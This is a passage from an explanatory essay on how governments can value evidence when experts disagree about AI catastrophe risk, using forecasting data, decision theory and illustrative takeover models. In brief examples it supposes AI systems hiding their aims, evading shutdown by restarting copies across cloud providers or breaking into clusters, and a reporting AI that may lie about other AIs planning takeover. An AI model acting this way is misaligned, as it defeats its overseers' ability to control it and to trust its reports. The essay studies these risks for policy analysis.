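A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to 19. With a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, their disagreement should shrink by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues report as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.5. The average of the two later gaps, weighted by probability, is 21.7, so the improvement is closer to one point than to the 1.2 they report.

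Even that depends on the compromise. If Yael used her own probability of a yes, she would expect the gap to be 22.7 points afterwards, the same as today, because her later forecasts must average out to her present one and Blake's forecast barely moves. Only someone who thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does should expect the question to bring the two forecasts closer.

The value of discrimination can also be negative, which means that people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. It was negative for the question about the five alignment researchers. In the middle pair for that question, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire at 0.0000001%. Riley would go down to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and up to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's estimate would stay the same either way. Since both thought a change of mind unlikely, they should expect their disagreement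 to grow by about 10%. One sceptic explained that these researchers think so differently from him that he wouldn't change his view just because they had changed theirs.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that closes most of the gap, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception. They agree about what AGI would mean but disagree about whether it will come, so learning whether it will come would close much of the gap between them. But the sceptics in the study started with such low estimates of the risk that they could expect only small changes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%.

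Forecasts that resolve in 2030 may also come too early to settle the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when things might go wrong, and a forecast that resolves in 2030 can't settle whether something will happen in the 22nd century.

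### Different probabilities and the same policy

One sceptic in the study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. The participant wrote that both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The two groups' median forecasts of the chance that AI would kill that many people within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. If a government would take the same action at both probabilities, finding out which group is right has no value for that decision.

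Whether the participant is right depends on how serious the action's drawbacks are. Suppose a measure would halve the risk. It would remove 12.5 percentage points of risk by the estimate of the concerned group, which puts the risk at 25%, and half a point by the estimate of the group that puts it at 1%. If the measure's drawbacks are as bad as a tenth of a point of risk, both groups should support it. If they are as bad as two points, only the concerned group should. The groups can therefore agree on a measure with small drawbacks, such as audits, and still disagree about one with larger drawbacks, such as a ban.

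In the illustrative example, the government gives takeover a 30% probability and the concerned adviser gives it 70%, but both choose strict limits, so their disagreement doesn't affect policy. If the hedging option were available, both would choose it instead, while the sceptic would still choose ordinary regulation. Their disagreement with the sceptic does affect policy, and it is as much about normal technology as about takeover.

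### When evidence brings people together

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update by Bayes' rule can't hold different probabilities for the same event if their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

The theorem works because another person's probability is evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each privately sees the result of one test with a likelihood ratio of four to one. One result points towards a takeover and the other away from it, so the forecasters move to 80% and 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. The two results cancel, and both forecasters return to 50%.

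The participants in the adversarial collaboration exchanged their numbers and reasons for eight weeks and still disagreed widely, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and notes that people may also find it hard to make their honest probabilities common knowledge. The groups' different views of how the world changes look very much like different priors.

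David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that people with different priors can come to agree. If two people consider the same things possible and keep seeing the same growing body of evidence, their forecasts of what they will see next become almost identical.

In the illustrative example, the advisers' weights on A differ by 68 percentage points, but they agree on how likely a positive result in the simulated company is under each model. One positive result would widen the gap to 80 points, because it would raise the concerned adviser's weight by more than the sceptic's. After five positive results from independent tests, the concerned adviser would be at 99.8% and the sceptic at 93%. If the sceptic had started at exactly zero, no number of tests would have changed his weight.

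Each adviser also expects the test to move the other towards their own view. The concerned adviser, using her own probabilities, expects the sceptic's weight on A to rise from 2% to an average of 4.8%. The sceptic, using his, expects her weight on A to fall from 70% to 50%. Both can therefore value the test as a way to persuade the other, even though it is of little use to either in choosing a policy.

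The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't arrive as a long series of independent tests. The theorem also concerns forecasts of future observations, and people can agree about those without agreeing about the models. For example, two observers could correctly predict the result of every test of an AI system and still never agree on whether it was hiding its aims.

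### When people read the same result differently

The advisers in the last example agreed on what the test meant. Suppose instead that the sceptic thinks the simulated company provokes the behaviour it is meant to detect, for instance because its tasks reward anyone who gets more access. He then gives a positive result a probability of 0.8 under both A and C, while the concerned adviser still gives it 0.2 under C. The concerned adviser therefore thinks a positive result favours takeover over C by four to one, while the sceptic thinks it does not help distinguish A from C. These numbers are also illustrative.

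| | Odds of A to C before | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A to C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned adviser | 7 to 1 | 4 | 28 to 1 |
| Sceptical adviser | 1 to 45 | 1 | 1 to 45 |

Both have followed Bayes' rule correctly, and they are further apart than before.

*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, proves that people who start from different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same infinite series of test results if they are unsure how often each model would produce a given result. Even slight doubt about this can be enough, depending on the form it takes.

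Suppose researchers run the test 10,000 times and 60% of the results are positive. Everyone now knows the rate almost exactly and will give the next test a 60% chance of being positive. But the advisers still have to judge how plausible that rate is under each model. Suppose the concerned adviser thinks it is four times as plausible under takeover as under normal technology, while the sceptic thinks it is equally plausible under both. Another 10,000 tests won't resolve this disagreement, because they would only confirm the rate. A different study could help, such as one that removed the rewards for extra access and checked whether the behaviour stopped.

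The adversarial collaboration produced cases of this problem. One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, scored higher with the concerned group than any question that would resolve by 2030. Yet of the 22 participants, ten would worry more if such growth happened, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change their view. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Within the concerned group, six would worry less and five would worry more.

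Even the METR question divided the concerned group. Some would take a yes to mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner than they had thought, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the danger by 2030. Forecasters may also differ about what a yes would involve. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found two such readings of the shutdown condition. It might be enough for an AI system to rent space from several cloud providers and restart its copies when one fails, or the system might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder.

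### How a group can value evidence

A group with different beliefs could pool its members' weights and calculate the value of evidence as if it were one person. In the illustrative example, averaging the two advisers' weights equally gives 0.36 to A, 0.14 to B and 0.50 to C. The test is worth 2.8 points at those weights, although it is worth 0.4 points to one adviser and nothing to the other.

These results are consistent because each adviser's own value for the test assumes that he or she is in charge. If the government acts on the pooled weights, it will impose strict limits without a test and choose stronger institutions after a negative result. The sceptic thinks strict limits would be a bad mistake and puts the probability of a negative result at 78%. By his own probabilities, the test would lower the expected loss from 17.5 to 12.3. It is therefore worth 5.2 points to him when someone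 else decides, and the average of 5.2 and 0.4 is 2.8. People can have good reason to pay for evidence that will never change their own minds if it might change the decision-maker's. The drawback of pooling is that the answer depends on the pooling rule and the weight each person gets, which the members may dispute as fiercely as the risk itself.

Each side could also pay for the evidence it considers valuable. In the example, the concerned adviser would fund the test and the sceptic would fund better figures on workers' income. The sides don't need to agree on anything, so this suits groups whose lists of cruxes overlap as little as those in the adversarial collaboration. But each side may end up with evidence that the other ignores, as Claire would ignore the alignment researchers.

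The advisers could also agree in advance on how to interpret each test result and which policy will follow from it. Suppose that each adviser has an even chance of getting their preferred policy without an agreement. Under the agreement, the government will impose strict limits if the test is positive and keep ordinary regulation if it is negative. The table shows the expected loss calculated with each adviser's own illustrative probabilities.

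| | Even chance of either policy | Let the test decide |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned adviser | 38.3 | 29.6 |
| Sceptical adviser | 11.4 | 7.1 |

Both advisers should sign, because the test picks the right policy more often than a coin toss does, and each thinks it will probably come out the way they expect. The test would have almost no value to either of them deciding alone, but here it is worth 8.7 points to one and 4.2 to the other because it determines whose preferred policy is adopted.

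Drawing up the agreement would also show whether the advisers interpret the test differently. If the sceptic believed the test would be positive 80% of the time even under C, he would expect a loss of 15.2 from following its result and would refuse the agreement. The advisers would then know they needed a better test before anyone paid for this one.

An agreement of this kind needs a precise threshold and a judge whom both sides accept. The adversarial collaboration planned to settle any ambiguity in a question about American AI regulation with a panel of forecasters, half recommended by each camp. It left a question about whether anyone had solved alignment to experts chosen by the team concerned about AI risk, and the answer would not have changed the median sceptic's view.

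In adversarial collaborations, researchers with rival theories of consciousness have tried to design experiments for which every theory makes a prediction. But according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, some theories can make one only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it. The search for common ground can also lead to experiments on side issues. An AI sceptic who agrees to a test of some minor claim could be proved wrong about it and still reasonably keep his main view.

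Expectations of changing people's minds should be modest. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. That could still be useful to a government, which needs to know when a policy would work but doesn't need anyone to give up their theory. Because the losing side may not be persuaded, the government also has reason to write down in advance what it will do after each result, so that its decision doesn't have to wait for agreement.

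### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Two people may also support the same policy because their disagreements offset each other. Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* and argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that it is a poor reason for a group to act.

Suppose two ministers both support a licence for training large AI models. One wants AI development to slow down and is 80% sure that the licence would slow it. The other wants development to speed up and is 80% sure that the licence would speed it up by removing the leading firms' small competitors. Each minister gains 10 points if the licence has the effect they want, loses 10 if it has the opposite effect, and loses one more point either way. These numbers are invented. Each minister expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 5 points, so both vote for the licence. But whichever effect it has, one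 minister gains 10 points, the other loses 10, and both lose the extra point. If they agreed on the probability that the licence would slow development, they could not both expect to gain from it.

Evidence can undo this kind of agreement. If a study showed what the licence would do, one minister would withdraw, and a law that needs both votes would fail. Each minister would therefore expect 0 points with the study instead of 5 without it, so both would rather not have it, even if it were free. The rule that a test can't have negative value holds for one person deciding alone but can fail for a group whose members have to agree.

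The advisers' agreement to let a test decide doesn't have this flaw, even though each of them expects to win. They share a table of losses and differ only in their weights. If two people with the same losses both prefer one plan to another, so will anyone who shares those losses and whose weights are an average of theirs. The ministers differ in what they want as well as in what they believe, so averaging their beliefs can destroy the agreement. Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ in both ways, a group that minimises expected loss generally can't respect every preference its members share unless it adopts one member's view.

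A government can test whether agreement on a policy is spurious by asking each supporter whether they would still want the policy if the other supporters were right about the facts. Neither minister would still want it. Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team both support independent audits, and their agreement seems less likely to be spurious. An auditor who checks a company's claims would be useful whether AI is about to escape control or will take decades to spread, and both camps want the public to know which is happening.

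## Valuing evidence when no probabilities can be given

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the weights in the invented example, because they think nobody can justify a probability for an AI catastrophe. A government that agrees with them can still do much of the analysis. As with the licence, it can work out the weight at which its choice of policy would change, then judge only whether the true weight is higher or lower.

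### The weight at which the choice changes

Suppose the only models are A (sudden takeover) and C (normal technology), and the government can choose only strict limits or ordinary regulation. The losses are the same illustrative numbers as before.

| Policy | Loss under A | Loss under C |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary regulation | 60 | 0 |

If A has weight p, C has weight 1 − p. The expected loss is 20p + 15(1 − p) with strict limits and 60p with ordinary regulation. The two are equal when p is 3/11, or about 27%. The government should choose ordinary regulation if p is lower than that and strict limits if it is higher.

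With perfect information, the government would lose 20 points under A and nothing under C, an average of 20p. The value of perfect information therefore depends on which side of the threshold the government is on:

value = 40p if p is below 3/11, and 15(1 − p) if p is above it

Below the threshold, the government uses ordinary regulation and would save 40 points if it learned that A was right. Above it, the government uses strict limits and would save 15 points if it learned that C was right. The table also gives the value of the test in a simulated company, which comes back positive with probability 0.8 if A is right and 0.2 if C is right.

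| Weight on A | Best policy | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ordinary regulation | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | Ordinary regulation | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | Ordinary regulation | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 27% (3/11) | Either | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% | Strict limits | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | Strict limits | 4.5 | 0 |
| 90% | Strict limits | 1.5 | 0 |

Both values peak at the threshold, as in the umbrella example. No study of which model is right can be worth more than 10.9 points, whatever anyone believes about takeover. The test is worth nothing if the weight on A is below about 9% or above 60%.

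A range of weights gives a range of values. If the government can say only that the weight on A is between 5% and 15%, perfect information is worth between 2 and 6 points. If the range is 10% to 60%, the information is worth 4 points at the low end and 6 at the high end, but as much as 10.9 at the threshold, which lies between them.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from the cost of a study to the weights on A that would justify it. If a study that would settle the matter costs the equivalent of 3 points, it is worth paying for when the weight on A is between 7.5% and 80%. Many people who refuse to name a probability would accept that it lies in that range.

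With all three models, the government needs more than one threshold. If B (gradual loss of control) has a weight of 20% and the government can also choose stronger institutions, ordinary regulation is best when the weight on A is below 5%, stronger institutions from 5% to about 29%, and strict limits above that.

The thresholds depend on the losses, which people can also dispute. In the table with two models, the threshold falls from 27% to 16% if ordinary regulation would lose 100 points under A instead of 60. It rises to 43% if strict limits would lose 30 points under C instead of 15. Still, a policy's losses are often easier to argue about than the probability of something that has never happened.

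### Choosing with a range of weights

Suppose the government thinks any weight on A from 2% to 30% is defensible and none is better than the others. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set of probabilities, used in place of a single number, imprecise probabilities. The threshold method settles the choice of policy only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Someone with a weight of 16%, the midpoint of this range, would choose ordinary regulation, but someone with the whole range needs a further rule.

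One rule is to prepare for the worst case by choosing the policy whose highest expected loss across the range is lowest. Another is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the range is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best one available. The table applies both rules to the illustrative losses.

| Policy | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 30% | Worst case | Largest regret |
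|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 15.1 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary regulation | 1.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 |

The worst-case rule selects strict limits, and the regret rule selects ordinary regulation. Both policies do worse as takeover becomes more probable, so a government using the worst-case rule acts as if the weight on A were 30%, whatever the lower end of the range is. In this table, the regret rule selects the same policy as using the midpoint of the range.

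The worst-case rule therefore depends heavily on whose estimates set the range. If every expert puts the weight between 2% and 10%, the rule favours ordinary regulation. Adding one expert who puts it at 30% would switch the recommendation to strict limits, however many others disagreed.

If the government refuses to give any weights, it has to consider every weight from 0 to 100%. Under either rule it then chooses strict limits, which have a worst-case loss of 20 points and a largest regret of 15. Perfect information is worth nothing under the worst-case rule, because the worst case is that A is right, and the government would lose 20 points even if it knew that in advance. Under the regret rule, though, perfect information would cut the largest regret from 15 points to zero. A government that cares only about the worst case therefore has no reason to find out whether its strict limits are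 necessary, which seems a serious fault in the rule.

The rules disagree again about the hedging option from the earlier example, which would lose 22 points under A and 8 under C. The regret rule selects it because its largest regret is 8. The worst-case rule keeps strict limits, because their largest loss is 20 and hedging's is 22. Strict limits would lose 2 fewer points than hedging under A but 7 more under C.

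### Aversion to unknown probabilities

People don't usually go as far as the worst-case rule, but many do dislike unknown probabilities, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for drawing a red ball, most people prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when the prize is for a black ball. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because someone who thinks red is less than 50% likely there should think black is more than 50% likely.

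Rules for deciding under model uncertainty often work in two stages. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, discusses rules that deal first with the uncertainty within each model and then with the uncertainty about which model is right. An analyst can be more cautious in the second stage than in the first. For example, she could square the loss under each model before averaging across models, so that large losses count disproportionately. With the illustrative losses, this would lower the weight on A needed to justify strict limits from 27% to less than 7%.

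Ambiguity aversion also changes the value of information. *Ambiguity and the value of information* (Snow, 2010) studies people who assign probabilities to the possible probabilities but dislike being unsure which is correct. According to *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010), Snow proved that information which removes the ambiguity is worth more to these people the greater the ambiguity and the more they dislike it.

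Attanasi and Montesano show how large the effect can be in a simple bet. A player wins if a green ball comes out of an urn with unknown numbers of green and blue balls. She can pay to learn the numbers first, but she has to play either way. By the standard calculation, the information is worth nothing, because it can't change what she does. An ambiguity-averse player will still pay for it. In their model, she gives each colour a decision weight, and the two weights can add up to less than 1. If she is indifferent to ordinary risk, the most she will pay is

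price = ½ × (prize for winning − prize for losing) × (1 − weight on green − weight on blue)

If the prizes are $100 and nothing and she gives each colour a weight of 0.4, she will pay up to $10 to learn the numbers, because she values the bet at $40 when she doesn't know them and at $50, on average, when she does. If she also dislikes ordinary risk, she will pay less, since the fee is a certain loss and the bet is still risky afterwards. If she can refuse to play after seeing the numbers, the information also has the usual kind of value, because it can change her decision.

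This is an exception to the principle that information has value only if it might change a choice. It is unclear whether governments should use this exception. A study that replaced a vague range with a firm 10% might reassure a minister, but it would not make the public any safer if the policy stayed the same.

### Finding out when a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making, which leaves probabilities until the end. The analyst starts with a plan and runs a computer model of its results under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. She marks the runs in which the plan fails by some agreed standard, such as doing much worse than an alternative. She then uses a statistical search to look for a short description of what the failures have in common. The planners revise the plan to cope with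 those conditions and repeat the process. Finally, they ask whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about. Planners have used the method for problems such as water supply in a changing climate.

The illustrative example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose two things are uncertain: the weight on A, and how well the government could enforce strict limits. Fully enforced, the limits cut the loss under A from 60 to 20. Half enforced, they cut it only to 40, and unenforced limits leave it at 60. Assume that they lose 15 points under C in every case. Strict limits fail, in the sense of doing worse than ordinary regulation, when

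share of enforcement < 0.375 × (1 − p) / p

If the weight on A is below 27%, the limits fail however well the government enforces them. At a weight of 50%, they work as long as enforcement is at least 37.5% effective, but at 30% it has to be at least 87.5% effective. So a government that puts the weight on A near 30% should look into enforcement before it adopts the limits. If it found, for example, that developers could easily move their computers abroad, that would count against the limits even if takeover were as likely as the government feared.

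The method can therefore show which questions matter without anyone supplying a probability, but it can't measure how much an answer is worth. The number of failed runs can't serve as a probability, because it depends on which runs the analyst chose. If she tried a hundred weights below 27% and ten above, strict limits would fail in most runs, but that would not be evidence against takeover. At the last step, when planners ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to matter, they must again compare a weight with a threshold. The method is most useful when many assumptions are uncertain and nobody can see in advance which combinations are dangerous.

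### When free evidence seems harmful

As with the walker's forecast, free evidence never does harm on average to someone with precise probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had already proved it in a note that appeared in print only 60 years after his death. Write f(a, k) for the probability of result k times the expected loss from action a after that result. Good's theorem is that

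Σₖ minₐ f(a, k) ≤ minₐ Σₖ f(a, k)

The left side is the expected loss if the person sees the result before choosing, and the right side is the expected loss if she chooses without it. The theorem holds because, after each result, the best action is at least as good as the one that was best without the evidence, so choosing after seeing the result is at least as good on average.

"Free" here means that learning the evidence doesn't change the actions or their losses. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives the example of someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to name the murderer. She may well refuse because knowing would spoil the book, so the information isn't free. Wheeler says that Bayesians usually answer supposed exceptions this way, by identifying a hidden drawback to learning the evidence.

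People with imprecise probabilities can seem to have a reason to avoid free evidence, even when it has no hidden drawbacks. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, then a second coin whose bias nobody knows, and hides both. The chance that the fair coin landed heads is 50%. She then says that the two coins landed alike. The chance that the fair coin landed heads is now equal to the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, if the second coin always lands heads, the fair coin must have landed heads too. The range would be just as wide if she had said that the coins landed differently. The listener therefore knew in advance that either report would replace a precise probability with complete uncertainty, an effect known as dilation.

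Suppose the listener can bet on the fair coin, winning $3 for heads and losing $1 for tails. Without the news, the bet has an expected gain of $1, so she should take it. After either piece of news, the expected gain could be anything from −$1 to $3. If she follows the worst-case rule, she will then refuse the bet and gain nothing. She can predict this, so she would pay her friend up to a dollar to keep quiet. Bradley and Steele get the same result with the same stakes, using 20 marbles divided in an unknown way between two urns.

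The same thing could happen with evidence about AI. Suppose the government gives A a weight of exactly 20% and C the remaining 80%, and asks an AI system to report whether other AI systems are planning a takeover. Nobody knows whether the reporting system is honest, so its chance of giving the correct answer could be anywhere from 20%, if it usually lies, to 80%, if it is mostly reliable.

| | Weight on A | Worst case, strict limits | Worst case, ordinary regulation |
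|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 16 | 12 |
| Report of danger | 6% to 50% | 17.5 | 30 |
| Report of safety | 6% to 50% | 17.5 | 30 |

Without the report, the government should keep ordinary regulation. After either report, the worst-case rule requires strict limits, even though the two reports are opposites. Before the government reads the report, strict limits have an expected loss of 16 and ordinary regulation 12, so the free report raises its expected loss by 4 points. A government that thought the system equally likely to be right or wrong would ignore the report.

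Good's proof fails here because it assumes that a person judges her options after the news by the same precise probabilities she used when deciding whether to listen. The worst-case bettor uses different probabilities depending on what she hears. She worries that the second coin favours tails if she hears that the coins landed alike, and that it favours heads if she hears that they landed differently. The coin can't favour both, and before the news these two worries cancelled out. The claim that she can always ignore the news is no longer true, because she knows that she won't ignore it once she has heard it.

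Some people do behave like this. In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko report an experiment in which information had a negative value when it prevented people from hedging against ambiguity, as the news about the coins does. The value people placed on information was correlated with their ambiguity aversion. Jian Li (2015) shows in theory that a person whose later choices always agree with her earlier plans dislikes partial information exactly when her preferences have a property closely related to ambiguity aversion. This is compatible with Snow's result, which is about information that removes the ambiguity. The news about the coins, like the AI system's report, reveals something but leaves the ambiguity in place.

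### Bradley and Steele's reply

Bradley and Steele start from three claims that can't all be true: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it can be rational to have imprecise probabilities, and every plausible rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence.

They explain the problem by imagining a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. One member is certain that the second coin always lands heads, and another that it always lands tails. By Good's theorem, each would want to hear the news if she could bet alone. But if the committee follows the worst-case rule, each knows that it will refuse the bet whatever the news is, because some member will always expect to lose. So they would all agree to pay not to hear the news.

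So they consider a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if every member thinks some other option is better. After the news, the committee may either bet or refuse, since its members disagree. For the member who thinks the second coin always lands heads, hearing the news is worth $1.50 if the committee then does what she would do, and −$0.50 if it does the opposite each time. Not hearing it is worth $1. Since the committee may do either, she can't say that hearing the news is worse, so the rule allows the committee to hear it.

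Bradley and Steele prove that this holds in general. One possible result of learning is the one any given member would get by making all the later choices herself, and by Good's theorem this is at least as good as not learning. Learning free evidence is therefore always permissible. The rule may also permit the committee to avoid the evidence, even at a small loss, but never requires it to. They conclude that the first of the three claims was too strong, and that a sound rule need only always permit learning free evidence. The permissive rule meets this standard, but the worst-case rule does not. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

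This is a good defence of imprecise probabilities, but it does little to help a government decide how much to pay for evidence. In the illustrative case of the AI system's report, the permissive rule allows either policy after either report. Reading the report could lower the expected loss by 4 points or raise it by 8, depending on whether the system is honest and which policies the government then chooses. The rule therefore allows the government to commission the report, refuse it, or pay a little to avoid it.

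A government can protect itself by deciding how to respond to the evidence before seeing it, if it can stick to that decision. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would try to go to the sirens once he heard them. In the illustrative case, the government could commit to keeping ordinary regulation whatever the report's conclusion. The report would then do neither harm nor good. To make it useful, the government would first have to learn more about the reporting system, for instance by testing it on cases with known answers.

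### Belief and Plausibility

Another proposal is to ask experts for two measures called Belief and Plausibility instead of probabilities. Lohn (2026) recommends this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The measures come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory, or Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

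Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Nobody has seen the other three. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might have stars as well. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

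For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. He writes these as a triplet, which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To turn a triplet into a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

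Very different triplets can give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. The first describes an expert who thinks she knows all she needs to and has mostly ruled out catastrophe. The second describes an expert who has almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

Experts can also disagree about the probability of a catastrophe while agreeing about the evidence for it. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration started at 25% and 0.1%. Lohn points out that these figures could come from the triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. Based on the reasons the groups gave, he thinks their Beliefs probably did differ, but nobody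 asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

Combining experts' judgments is harder. Lohn considers two invented experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and put the rest of their confidence in no catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports a catastrophe and the other's supports no catastrophe. Two standard rules treat this conflict differently.

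| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Shared out in proportion among the other parts | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Yager's rule | Counted as ignorance | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Under both rules, the combined Belief is far below either expert's figure. This makes sense if the experts have independent evidence, because each then has different strong evidence against a catastrophe. But experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would give these two a combined figure of about 17%.

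The result depends even more on what the experts meant by the rest of their confidence. If the first expert's other 85% and the second's other 80% reflected ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, both rules would give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same two probabilities can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. An analyst who has only those probabilities can't tell which is right, which is a good reason to ask the experts the further questions.

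Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining experts' judgments is always best, and that some give paradoxical results. He also acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability. Experts would still be putting numbers on things they don't know, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. His main aim is to help people describe and communicate uncertainty, which he considers more important here than accuracy.

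He also suggests that high Plausibility could motivate stronger policies. That argument needs care, because ignorance raises the Plausibility of almost any claim. If nobody knows much about what strict limits on AI would do, the claim that they would lead to a disaster also has high Plausibility.

The brief doesn't offer a way to value information. It includes no actions or losses, so it can't show whether an answer would change a decision. But where it is reasonable to treat Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, a government could use them with the threshold method. Suppose the two triplets for 0.25 described the weight on A in the illustrative two-model table. With the first triplet, the weight is exactly 25%, ordinary regulation is the better policy, and perfect information is worth 10 points. With the second, the weight could be anything from 0.1% to 99.7%, so either policy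 could be better, and perfect information could be worth anything from 0.04 to 10.9 points.

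## Acting now or waiting for the evidence

The earlier calculations assumed that a test result arrives while the government can still choose. In the illustrative example without the hedging option, the test in a simulated company is worth 4.4 points. If the test has a 50% chance of finishing in time, it is worth 2.2 points, minus whatever the government loses by waiting. If the government has already taken a step it can't undo, a later result is worth nothing to it, however accurate the test is.

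The government can act while it waits for the result. Suppose a fifth of the loss under each model occurs before the result arrives. Suppose also that strict limits can't be undone, because the companies they drive abroad won't come back, but that the government can replace either of the other policies at any time. The table compares three first steps, again with illustrative numbers.

| First step | Expected loss before the result | Expected loss after it | Total |
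|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits for good | 4.5 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| Stronger institutions, then follow the test | 4.6 | 14.5 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary regulation, then follow the test | 5.6 | 14.5 | 20.1 |

Strict limits would be the best policy if no evidence were coming, but here they are the worst first step. Strengthening institutions first loses only 0.1 points more than limits would during the wait, and the government can still impose strict limits after a positive result.

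Whether to wait for the evidence depends on when the danger comes. A sudden takeover could easily happen during the wait. If more than about two thirds of the loss under A (sudden takeover) would occur before the result arrived, the government should impose strict limits at once, even though it could never lift them.

### Keeping options open

Economists worked out the theory of such choices for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied projects that permanently destroy something whose value is not yet known.

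Suppose a town can drain a marsh to make farmland worth $10 million a decade. The marsh is worth either nothing or $18 million a decade, with even odds, and the town will learn which in ten years. The town considers only the next two decades. If it drains the marsh now, it expects to gain $1 million each decade, or $2 million in all. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first decade, then drains the marsh only if the marsh turns out to be worthless, which gives it an even chance of gaining $10 million. Waiting is therefore worth $5 million, so the town should wait even though draining looks profitable today.

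A planner who ignored the coming news would value waiting at only $1 million, the expected gain from draining the marsh blindly ten years later. With the news, waiting is worth $5 million. The $4 million difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. For the town, the value of information in the whole decision is $3 million, because without any news it would drain the marsh now and gain $2 million.

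The argument changes if waiting can also cause a permanent loss. Suppose a neighbouring town might drain its own marsh first and take all the customers. If the chance of that is above 60%, the first town should drain its marsh now.

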